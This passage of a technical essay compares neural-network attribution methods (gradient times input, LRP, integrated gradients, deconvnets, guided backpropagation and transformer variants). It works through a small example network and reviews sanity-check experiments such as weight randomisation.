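| Integrated gradients from (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value, with 0 for a missing pixel | 4.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 |

Seven of the ten rows add up to the score, but they divide it in five different ways, and the second pixel's share is negative, zero or positive depending on the row. Requiring the correct total rules out some methods as decompositions, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones divides the score properly. Bach and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the conservation rule allows many solutions.

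### What counts as zero

Gradient times input gives a pixel with the value 0 no relevance, so the result depends on which colour the number 0 stands for. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how much this matters. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To compensate, they changed only the biases of the first layer:

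$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

where $m$ is the shift. Every unit then has the same activity as before. The two networks have the same weights and gradients and give the same output for every digit, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

The gradient maps for the two networks were identical, as follows from the algebra. But gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline each gave different heatmaps for the two networks.

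The example network's filters only compare neighbouring pixels, so its biases don't need to change when every pixel shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 3 from each pixel turns the image (3, 1, 2) into (0, −2, −1). The hidden units, the score and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input changes from (6, −1, −2) to (0, 2, 1). The first pixel goes from having the largest share to having none. The shares still add up to 3, so checking their total would not reveal the change.

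One can answer that a sensible baseline solves the problem. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, with "black" meaning the lowest value in each version of the data, integrated gradients gave the same heatmap for both networks. LRP has a similar remedy. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends a special formula for the first layer, which replaces each contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

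$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, and $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. Adding the same constant to $x_i$, $l_i$ and $h_i$ leaves this expression unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues didn't test this formula, only LRP with zero as its reference and a related method that takes its reference from the statistics of the data.

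They then tested shifts that differ from pixel to pixel, which a uniform black baseline can't correct. In one experiment they worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat to find a shift that would make the cat appear in the heatmap of a particular digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared with gradient times input, with LRP and with integrated gradients from either baseline, although the network's predictions did not change. Someone who knew about the shift could add it to the baseline too, and integrated gradients would then give the original heatmap. The experiment therefore shows that a decomposition compares the image with something else and that a heatmap printed without its baseline is incomplete, but it doesn't show that decomposition is impossible.

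The choice of zero also affects the argument that a relevant feature has to be present in the image. Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain why a network might classify a handwritten 3 as a 9. The heatmap marked the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, as evidence against a 9, and the gap at the lower left as evidence for it. This is a good explanation, but both gaps are empty background. If the background had the value 0, the basic formula would assign the gaps zero relevance, so the background was presumably stored as some other number.

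The zero point of the score is just as uncertain. Samek and colleagues note that LRP was originally developed for classifiers with two possible answers, where a score of 0 means maximal uncertainty. With many classes, the correct class only needs to score highest, and the point of greatest uncertainty may well be at a positive score. In the example, adding 10 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the score to be divided among the pixels from 3 to 13. If the added 10 counts as a bias, the pixels keep their old shares, which no longer add up to the score.

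### A credit of 6 for a drop of 3

Gradient times input assigns 6 to the first pixel, although setting that pixel to 0 lowers the score by only 3. It is the same calculation as the linear prediction of the score drop, which was twice the true value for this pixel. If "relevance" means how much the score would drop without the pixel, this decomposition gives the wrong answer.

The defence is that 6 describes a different change. When only the first pixel goes dark, C switches on and offsets part of the loss. When the whole image fades evenly to black, A and B stay on until the end and C stays off. The first pixel then accounts for a loss of 6, which the other two pixels partly offset. The shares of the first two pixels add up to 5, and setting both to 0 does lower the score by exactly 5. So 6 is correct as the first pixel's share when the whole image dims, but it is a poor guide to the effect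 of covering that pixel alone.

### Sensitivity as a question of its own

Sensitivity analysis doesn't have to divide up the score to be useful. Ancona and colleagues separate local methods, which describe the effect of very small changes, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

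$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10. Suppose the person has put 10,000 into the first investment and 100 into the second. The first then contributes 10,500 to the future capital and the second contributes 1,000. These contributions show where the money will come from, while the derivatives show that another 100 would return more in the second investment.

A gradient correctly shows which small change would affect the score most, and it needs no baseline to do so. The objection is right that this doesn't explain why the score is 3 and not 0. But it goes too far if it implies that sensitivity explains nothing, because someone who asks for an explanation may want to know which changes would alter the decision. Samek and colleagues themselves say that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem, although they also rank it below LRP based on tests that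 remove pixels.

Researchers still use both methods. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies them to models of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour. It recommends LRP for checking which variables a network relies on, but describes LRP as less suited to diagnosing how unstable the system itself is. It also classes LRP and gradient times input as methods with an implicit baseline, and advises researchers to justify the LRP formula they choose for each layer.

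## Whether deconvolution and the gradient are the same computation

Simonyan and colleagues argued in 2013, about a month after Zeiler and Fergus's paper appeared, that the gradient and the deconvnet are nearly the same computation. They compared the two procedures layer by layer and found a difference only at the ReLUs. A deconvnet picture can be read as a kind of sensitivity map if that difference is minor, but otherwise it needs some other interpretation.

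### The comparison, layer by layer

Let $f$ be the number to explain, such as a unit's activity or a class score, and let $X_n$ and $X_{n+1}$ be the values that enter and leave layer $n$. The gradient's backward signal is $\partial f/\partial X_n$, and $R_n$ stands for the deconvnet's. For a convolution with the filter $K_n$, the backward steps are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \hat{K}_n, \qquad R_n = R_{n+1} \star \hat{K}_n$$

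where $\star$ is convolution and $\hat{K}_n$ is the flipped filter. The operation is the same in both.

The example network shows why the derivative involves a flipped filter. The filter (−1, 1) computes $x_2 - x_1$ for unit C and $x_3 - x_2$ for unit B. Suppose the backward signal is $c$ at C and $b$ at B. The first pixel affects only C, with a weight of −1, so it receives $-c$. The third affects only B, with a weight of 1, so it receives $b$. The second affects both, so it receives $c - b$. This is the signal $(c, b)$ weighted by (1, −1), which is the filter in reverse order. Similarly, in fully connected layers, both methods multiply the backward signal by the transposed weight matrix.

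At a max-pooling layer, the deconvnet's switches send the signal to the position of the largest value, exactly as the gradient computation does.

The ReLU rules are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0), \qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient keeps the signal where the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvnet keeps it where the signal itself is positive. That gives four cases, and the class 1 score of the example network includes three of them:

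| Input to the unit | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvnet | Unit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Passes it on | Passes it on | A |
| Positive | Negative | Passes it on | Blocks it | B |
| Negative | Positive | Blocks it | Passes it on | C |
| Negative | Negative | Blocks it | Blocks it | None |

If the two signs were independent and each was positive half the time, the rules would disagree at half the units in every layer.

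The two methods can also start from different values, but this changes only the overall brightness of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus start from a unit's activity, while a gradient starts from 1. For unit A, with an activity of 2, the deconvnet gives (2, −2, 0) and the gradient gives (1, −1, 0). The first result is twice the second because doubling the starting value doubles the result of every later step.

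### Does the gradient generalise the deconvnet?

Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient methods generalise the deconvnet, because one can compute the gradient for a unit in any layer, not just a convolutional one. Their own comparison undermines this reason, because a deconvnet can pass through a fully connected layer by using the transposed weights. Researchers later started deconvnets from class scores this way.

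The word "generalise" is also too strong. It would normally mean that the deconvnet is a special case of the gradient, but no setting of backpropagation makes it block the signal at B and pass it at C. The two methods agree when every unit's input and backward signal have the same sign, or when the network has no ReLUs. It's more accurate to call both methods cases of a broader procedure with a choice of ReLU rule. Zeiler and Fergus did not compare the deconvnet with backpropagation in their 2013 preprint, but added a comparison in the 2014 version.

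Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the broader procedure as a single formula. If a unit's input is $y$ and the signal from above is $R$, the signal it passes down is

$$T = h(R)\,\frac{\partial g(y)}{\partial y}$$

For the gradient, $h$ leaves the signal unchanged and $g$ is the ReLU. For the deconvnet, $h$ is the ReLU and $g$ leaves the input unchanged, so the derivative of $g$ is 1. A third method, guided backpropagation, uses the ReLU for both.

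### Applying both conditions

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation while testing which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. They replaced max pooling with convolutions that move two positions at a time. Their photograph classifier, which had 12 convolutional layers, got the top class wrong for 41.2% of the validation photographs, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, which had about six times as many weights. This showed that a network could do without max pooling, and therefore without switches.

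The lack of switches was useful for the lowest layers, because the deconvnet could show what a filter had learned without using a photograph. For higher layers, the deconvnet without switches produced no sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues argue that this is because higher units respond to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture can represent them, and a useful picture has to be based on a particular photograph.

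Guided backpropagation uses the photograph through the ReLU mask. It passes a signal on only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. The second condition, which gives the method its name, removes the signals of units that lower the activity being explained. These are the three maps for class 1 of the example network:

| Method | Signal passes if | Signal at A, B and C | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
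| Gradient | the unit is on | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | both hold | (2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0) |

The guided map leaves out B, which lowers the score for class 1, and C, which is inactive. It therefore gives the third pixel no relevance, although brightening that pixel lowers the score.

To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the longer strides in their trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling, which supplied switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledge that adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again produced the cleaner pictures.

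The evidence for the deconvnet's failure is stronger than that for the guided method's success. The failure follows from how the deconvnet works, so a few pictures are enough to illustrate it, whereas the only evidence for the guided method's success is how clean its pictures look. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither method computes a true gradient, only an "imputed version".

### One map for every image

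As the example network showed, the deconvnet map for a class is the same for every image when there are no switches, so it can be badly wrong as a measure of sensitivity. If the image is (1, 3, 2) instead of (3, 1, 2), units A and B are off, C has an activity of 2, and the score of class 1 is 2. Brightening the second pixel raises the score and brightening the first lowers it, so the gradient and the guided map are both (−1, 1, 0). The deconvnet map is still (1, −1, 0), which has the wrong sign for both pixels with a nonzero gradient.

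Samek and colleagues show the same thing with a network without pooling layers, trained on handwritten digits. When they rotated a 3 slightly, the heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation turned with it, but the deconvnet heatmap did not change. They also explain why typical features can't replace an explanation of an individual image. Wheels and a handlebar may be typical of the class "bicycle", but if they are hidden in a photograph, they can't be the reason for its classification, which may instead depend on the cyclist.

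They do see one advantage in the deconvnet's rule. Rectification changes the signal continuously, while the ReLU mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1, and they think this continuity helps the deconvnet capture whole objects and not just local details. The example network partly supports this. The gradient jumps between the nearly identical images (3, 1.99, 2) and (3, 2.01, 2), while the deconvnet map stays at (1, −1, 0), but this is because the map uses nothing from the image. With max pooling, a deconvnet map also jumps whenever a different value becomes the largest in its region.

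Max pooling restores some of the missing information. Units B and C apply the same filter at two positions, so one could pool them into a unit P that takes the larger of the two values. For the image (3, 1, 2), B is larger, and projecting P back with a signal of 1 gives (0, −1, 1). For (1, 3, 2), C is larger and the result is (−1, 1, 0). The gradient and the guided method give the same maps for P, because in both cases the switch sends the signal to a unit that is on.

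Nie and colleagues argue that this is the usual case. The largest value in a pooling region is probably positive, so the switches usually send the signal to a unit that the ReLU mask would also let through, and a deconvnet with max pooling behaves much like guided backpropagation. The two methods differ when every unit in a region is off. In the image (3, 2, 1), B and C are both 0, but the switch still records one of them, and the deconvnet sends the signal to a unit where guided backpropagation would block it. If each unit were on half the time, independently of the others, this would happen in one in 16 of the 2 by 2 regions. It probably happens more often in trained networks, where neighbouring units tend to respond together.

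An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports the argument. They gave a photograph of a cat to a small network with random weights. The deconvnet map was noise until they added a max-pooling layer, which made the cat recognisable. The cat was recognisable in the guided backpropagation map with or without pooling, and the gradient was noise in both cases.

### Eight ways to reverse a network

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, put these methods into one framework. Each forward layer takes an input $x$ and produces an output $y$ plus some auxiliary information $r$. The corresponding reversed layer receives the backward signal $\hat{y}$ and the same $r$, and produces a signal $\hat{x}$ with the shape of the original input:

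$$x \mapsto (y, r), \qquad (\hat{y}, r) \mapsto \hat{x}$$

If $r$ contained all of $x$, the reversed layer could just copy $x$ from it. The interesting cases are those where $r$ contains much less, and Mahendran and Vedaldi call $r$ the bottleneck.

Backpropagation gives one way to reverse any layer, and the smallest bottleneck it needs depends on the layer's type. A convolutional or fully connected layer needs none, because its derivative is the same for every input. A ReLU layer needs only its mask, and a max-pooling layer needs only its switches. None of these bottlenecks includes the strengths of the activations.

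The example network shows how little this can be. Its three ReLUs have only four possible masks, leaving out ties, because exactly one of A and C is on. Over all possible images, the gradient of the class 1 score therefore takes only four values:

| Units that are on | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| A only | (2, −2, 0) | (2, −2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
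| B and C | (−1, 2, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| C only | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

The guided method has two maps, because it always blocks B. The deconvnet has one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi then varied three choices independently: whether to unpool with the switches or put each value at the centre of its region, whether to apply the ReLU mask, and whether to rectify the backward signal. They named three of the eight resulting architectures. SaliNet is the gradient, DeConvNet is Zeiler and Fergus's method, and DeSaliNet combines the two and has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. They note that only SaliNet has an immediate interpretation, because it computes a derivative.

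Leaving out both the mask and the rectification gives (1, 0, −1) for class 1 of the example network. Without the ReLUs, the score would be $2(x_1 - x_2) - (x_3 - x_2) + (x_2 - x_1) = x_1 - x_3$, and its gradient is this vector.

They applied all eight architectures to a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. Rectifying the backward signal had the largest effect, since the object's edges didn't appear without it. The ReLU masks made the pictures much sharper, while the switches helped only slightly. The version with rectification and masks but no switches was arguably crisper than the standard deconvnet. Skipping the contrast normalisation in the backward pass, as Zeiler and Fergus did, made little difference.

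This helps explain why Zeiler and Fergus got less clear pictures when they replaced rectification with the ReLU mask. They had removed the step that matters most for edges. Guided backpropagation uses both rectification and the mask.

The switches add little when the masks are also available, but they are the only detailed information the deconvnet has about the image. Their small effect here is therefore consistent with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that the deconvnet fails without them.

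Switches do contain a lot of information. Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct the image from the classifier's output and various parts of the bottleneck. With only the switches, the reconstruction error was 36% lower than with only the masks. With both, it was 15% lower than with the switches alone. A network trained for reconstruction can learn how best to use the positions, whereas a deconvnet applies fixed rules, so switches could matter more than masks in one experiment and less in the other.

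To explain why the pictures look so much like the original, they draw an analogy with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). An image's edges remain recognisable if its amplitudes are replaced with random numbers but its phases are kept. Masks and switches likewise record where units responded but not how strongly. Polarity also fits the analogy, since reversing a wave's sign shifts it by half a cycle. A ReLU's output is never negative, and rectification keeps the backward signal non-negative too.

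The analogy fits Zeiler's earlier finding that most of the structure in a projection disappeared when the pooling positions were unrelated to the activations, though it doesn't prove anything about a particular network. It also suggests caution, because a picture made mainly from recorded positions will resemble the photograph whatever the unit does.

### What the changed rule gives up

In software, one can switch between the methods by changing only how the backward pass goes through a ReLU. The library that Grün and colleagues published in 2016 offers the deconvnet, the gradient and guided backpropagation as three options for this step.

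Mathematically, the difference is large. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to build the derivative of a whole network from the exact derivatives of its layers. If another rule replaces one layer's derivative, the result may not be the derivative of the class score. For example, when the third pixel of the image (3, 1, 2) rises from 2 to 2.1, the score of class 1 falls from 3 to 2.9, as the gradient of −1 predicts. The deconvnet and the guided method both give that pixel 0, which as a derivative would wrongly predict no change in the score.

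In a network this small, both altered maps are still gradients of simple functions. The guided map is the exact gradient of $2A + C$, which is the class 1 score without B, the only unit that lowers that score. The deconvnet map is the gradient of the same sum with the ReLUs removed, $2(x_1 - x_2) + (x_2 - x_1) = x_1 - x_2$. One could therefore defend the guided map as showing how sensitive the evidence for a class is to each input, leaving out the evidence against it.

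This defence doesn't extend easily to deep networks, where the sign of a unit's backward signal depends on which of the units above it are on, and therefore on the image. So there is no fixed set of negative weights we could delete to get a network whose gradient is the guided map.

Whether the difference between the two computations matters depends on what the picture is for. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see the pattern that excited a unit, which doesn't require a derivative as long as another check supports the picture, as their grey-square test did. Reading the same picture as a ranking of pixels by their influence on the class score does require one. Simonyan and colleagues were right that the two computations are nearly identical, but they differ enough that a deconvnet map can't be interpreted as a gradient.

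### Networks without ReLUs or max pooling

Many current vision models have neither max-pooling nor ReLUs, the two parts this comparison depends on. A vision transformer reduces an image to a smaller grid with strided linear projections, and some versions later merge neighbouring patches with another linear step. The gradient passes back through these steps using the transposed weights, as a deconvnet would, and there are no switches to record.

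Transformers often replace the ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. GELU has no on/off mask. At an input of −1, its output is −0.16 and its slope is −0.08. Since the output can be negative, a valid reconstruction of the layer may also contain negative values, so Zeiler and Fergus's reason for rectifying no longer applies.

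Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still defines deconvolution and guided backpropagation as changes to the backward pass through ReLU units. A transformer that uses GELUs instead has no such units, so a program that changes only ReLUs returns the ordinary gradient, and the methods are in that trivial sense the same computation.

Researchers continue to alter the backward pass, but at other layers. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer of a vision transformer as an operation $L(X)$, which itself depends on the input $X$, applied to that input. Leaving out constants, the derivative then has two parts:

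$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The first part is what the layer does to this input. The second is how that operation would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE drops the second part because it can amplify small, unstable fluctuations. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up sensitivity to infinitesimal changes.

One rule for the backward pass treats the factor that multiplies each input as fixed, dropping the gradient term for how that factor changes with the input. For a GELU at −1, dropping this term changes the slope from −0.08 to 0.16. In an attention layer, which mixes information from different patches using weights computed from the image, the rule treats those weights as fixed. For a ReLU, dropping the term changes nothing, because a ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 and a slight change in the input doesn't change that factor. In a plain ReLU network,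 the rule therefore gives the true gradient, unlike the deconvnet's rule.

DAVE also averages over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image and multiplies the result by the pixel values. On one vision transformer, it scored 60.2% on a test of locating the right object, compared with 32.7% for gradient times input. The averaging may account for much of that difference. The comparison covers six other methods but neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation, so it doesn't show how those two would perform if adapted to transformers.

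Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, change the derivative for a different reason, to make the pixel shares add up to the class score. The true gradient gets in the way at layer normalisation, which divides a patch's values by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values $x_i$ leaves the output practically unchanged, so the derivative in that direction is zero:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

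Gradient times input then assigns shares that sum to zero, whatever the class score is. HiLRP avoids this by treating the standard deviation as a constant. It also holds the attention weights constant. Ordinary automatic differentiation computes the rest, much as it did for guided backpropagation.

Unlike with the deconvnet, one can check whether the altered rules achieve their purpose. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, fixing the attention weights preserved 0.82 of the relevance, where 1 would be exact, while an earlier rule for attention preserved 0.29. They also found that heatmaps whose shares had fallen to zero could still locate objects well, so looking at the heatmaps would not have revealed the fault.

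## Whether the maps depend on the class and on what the network learned

Each method can produce a separate heatmap for each class. If the heatmap for "dog" is the same as the one for "sports car", it can't explain why the network chose "dog". A heatmap that stays the same after random numbers replace the trained weights can't explain what the network learned either. Either kind of heatmap may still look convincing, because most test photographs contain one main object, and any heatmap that outlines that object will seem to fit the label.

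### The example network's second class

The score of class 2 is A − 3B + 2C, so its backward signal starts at 1, −3 and 2 instead of 2, −1 and 1. For the image (3, 1, 2), the maps for the two classes are:

| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1, absolute values scaled to a maximum of 1 | Class 2, same scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1, −1) | (1, 2, −3) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.67, 1) |
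| Guided backpropagation | (2, −2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The gradient ranks the first pixel highest for class 1 and the third pixel highest for class 2. Guided backpropagation blocks B, which counts against both classes, and C, which is off. Only A is left, so the choice of class changes only the map's brightness. The deconvnet lets A and C through, and since they apply opposite filters, the map depends only on which has the larger weight. A has the larger weight for class 1 and C for class 2, so the map's sign flips. Many researchers take absolute values and rescale them for display, and after that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet distinguishes the classes.

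The guided map for class 2 is also wrong as a measure of sensitivity. It gives the second pixel a value of −1, but brightening that pixel raises the class 2 score at a rate of 2.

This agreement between classes depends on the weights. If B had a weight of 3 for class 2 instead of −3, the guided map for class 2 would be (1, −4, 3), which is very different from the map for class 1. The ReLU rule therefore allows a guided map to depend on the class, but only experiments can show how much it does in a large network.

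### Starting from a different unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the map depends on the chosen unit, using AlexNet and a photograph of a house. They ran the network forward once and stored the ReLU masks and switches. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed for the gradient, the deconvnet or the guided rule, particularly in the deepest layers.

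Keeping the masks and switches fixed was fair because they come from the forward pass, which is the same whichever unit is being explained. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the masks and switches determine most of each picture, and that the pictures therefore reveal little about individual units.

This result casts doubt on Zeiler and Fergus's projections. The photographs they used were typical of what each feature map responds to, so a projection that mostly reproduces the photograph would look like a picture of the feature, even if it had started from another unit. However, Zeiler and Fergus projected from layers 2 to 5, and swapping units made the least difference above those layers, so the result is stronger evidence against deconvnet maps of class scores than against the original pictures. It doesn't affect the search for an artificial image that excites a unit, because that search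 starts from noise and computes new masks and switches at every step.

### Finding objects without knowing their class

The gradient and guided maps tended to highlight the main object in a photograph, whichever unit they started from, while deconvnet maps of class scores were nearly uniform. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this on 4,276 photographs with the main object outlined. They made a map of the highest class score for each photograph and passed it to a segmentation program, GrabCut. The overlap score below is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines, as a percentage of the area inside either.

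| Map given to GrabCut | Overlap, AlexNet | Pixels labelled correctly, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 82.82% | 56.33 |
| Guided rule | 55.57 | 82.31% | 56.25 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 75.85% | 48.16 |
| Fixed blob, the same for every photograph | 46.27 | 78.97% | |

The blob is the baseline that Simonyan and colleagues' localisation test lacked. It uses no network and still scores 46.27, largely because GrabCut does so much of the segmentation. The gradient scores about 11 points higher than the blob and the deconvnet 2 points higher, but the deconvnet labels fewer pixels correctly than the blob does.

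The photographs covered 445 kinds of object, but the networks' training classes included only 215 of them. The maps could therefore outline objects for which the network had no class. This is useful for segmentation, but it means finding the object is poor evidence that a map explains the score of a particular class.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie and colleagues proposed in 2018 that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet produce clear maps because they partly reconstruct the input image. They proved a version of this for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. Every weight was drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Such a network has learned nothing, so a faithful map of it should contain nothing recognisable.

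Let $y$ be the patch of the image under a filter $w$, and let $V$ be the weight from that unit to the class being explained. Apart from scaling, the guided map adds up the following term over all filters and patches:

$$\max(V, 0)\; w\; \mathbf{1}(w^T y > 0)$$

The first factor is the rectification, and the last is the ReLU mask. The proof then has five main steps:

1. If there are many filters, their average contribution at each patch is close to its expected value.
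2. $V$ and $w$ are independent, so this expected value is the product of two separate ones.
3. The expected value of $\max(V,0)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive and the same for every class.
4. The mask keeps only the filters that point to the same side as $y$. Their sideways components are as likely to be positive as negative and cancel out, which leaves $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$.
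5. Each patch therefore gets back a scaled copy of itself. Putting the overlapping copies in place gives approximately the original image, provided the patches have similar lengths and one ignores the borders.

The class disappears at step 3. Multiplying the results of steps 3 and 4 gives

$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which contains the patch but nothing about the class.

A small example with eight filters of two weights each shows how this works. The filters all have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, starting with (1, 0). The patch (3, 1) turns on four of them. These four add up to (2.4, 1), which already points in nearly the same direction as the patch, whereas all eight add up to zero.

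The same calculation explains why the other two methods give noise in this network. The gradient doesn't rectify, so the first factor becomes the expected value of $V$, which is 0. The deconvnet has no mask, so the second factor becomes the expected value of $w$, which is also 0. If max pooling is added, the deconvnet's switches act as an approximate mask, and it also recovers the image, though imperfectly.

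The filters need to be small because the number of filters required for a good recovery grows with the number of weights in each one. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours require at most on the order of a thousand. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

Their argument for trained networks is looser. Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so the maps omit patches without edges and recover only part of the image. To explain why the class still doesn't matter, Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The histograms of the two units' weights were very similar, and they inferred that all units in that layer would have nearly the same map. This doesn't follow, because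 units with identical histograms can have opposite maps. Units A and C of the example network do, since both have the weights 1 and −1 but in opposite order.

For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random, made a map for each and measured the Euclidean distance between the two normalised maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolutional networks or guided backpropagation, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights.

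A standard attack shifted every pixel in a photograph of a panda very slightly, in the direction that increases the network's error. VGG-16 then labelled the panda "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

### Is the gradient sensitive to the class?

Nie and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity map depends on the class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi saw hardly any change when they swapped units. The two pairs of tests used different networks, but they differed more in how they measured change. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, and people mostly notice which object is bright and how far the bright area extends. Nie and colleagues subtracted one map from the other pixel by pixel. Two maps can cover the same object with different speckles, so that they look alike but differ greatly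 when compared pixel by pixel.

The example network shows how much the choice of measure matters. If each map is scaled to length 1, these are the distances between the maps for classes 1 and 2:

| Method | Distance with signs | Distance between absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 0 |

With signs, the deconvnet is as sensitive to the class as any method could be. Without them, it is completely insensitive.

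The two findings are therefore compatible. The class probably has little effect on a gradient map's general location but a large effect on its fine pattern. Neither experiment shows that the changes in the fine pattern mean anything. In Nie and colleagues' theory, the gradient of a random network is noise that differs between classes, and the distances were indeed large for the random VGG-16, which had learned nothing about any class. A large distance is necessary but not sufficient for a map to explain a class.

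The panda test has a similar limitation. The attack changed the image and the ReLU masks as well as the label, and a gradient map can differ sharply between two nearly identical images with the same label. An equally small random change that left the label at "panda" would have been a useful control. Without it, the test is stronger evidence against guided backpropagation and the deconvnet than for the gradient.

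### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Another way to test a heatmap is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They began with the layer that outputs the class scores and worked down to the first layer, making new heatmaps at every stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. The largest network was Inception v3, a photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

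They compared the heatmaps before and after with several measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch and is 1 for identical pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights. The gradient maps did, so the gradient passed. They reported that guided backpropagation failed because its maps didn't change however much of the network they randomised.

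This last claim was too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own results, guided backpropagation still failed the test for the later layers. Nie and colleagues had found the same difference between early and later layers in VGG-16. Guided maps looked the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random, but became blurry when only the first convolutional layer was random. Guided maps therefore depend on the early filters the network learned, and much less on the last layers, where the network combines features into class scores.

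In maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible outline to multiplication by the image, which keeps a digit visible against its black background even when the gradient is random.

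Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new pictures, because the labels had no real connection to the pictures. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided maps changed too, but they still gave most of a digit positive relevance, and someone could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

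Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without a trained network or labels. They show how this similarity can arise in a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. In an area of uniform colour, the units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there. It changes only near an edge, so even a true gradient can look like an edge map.

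### Why some backward passes forget the class

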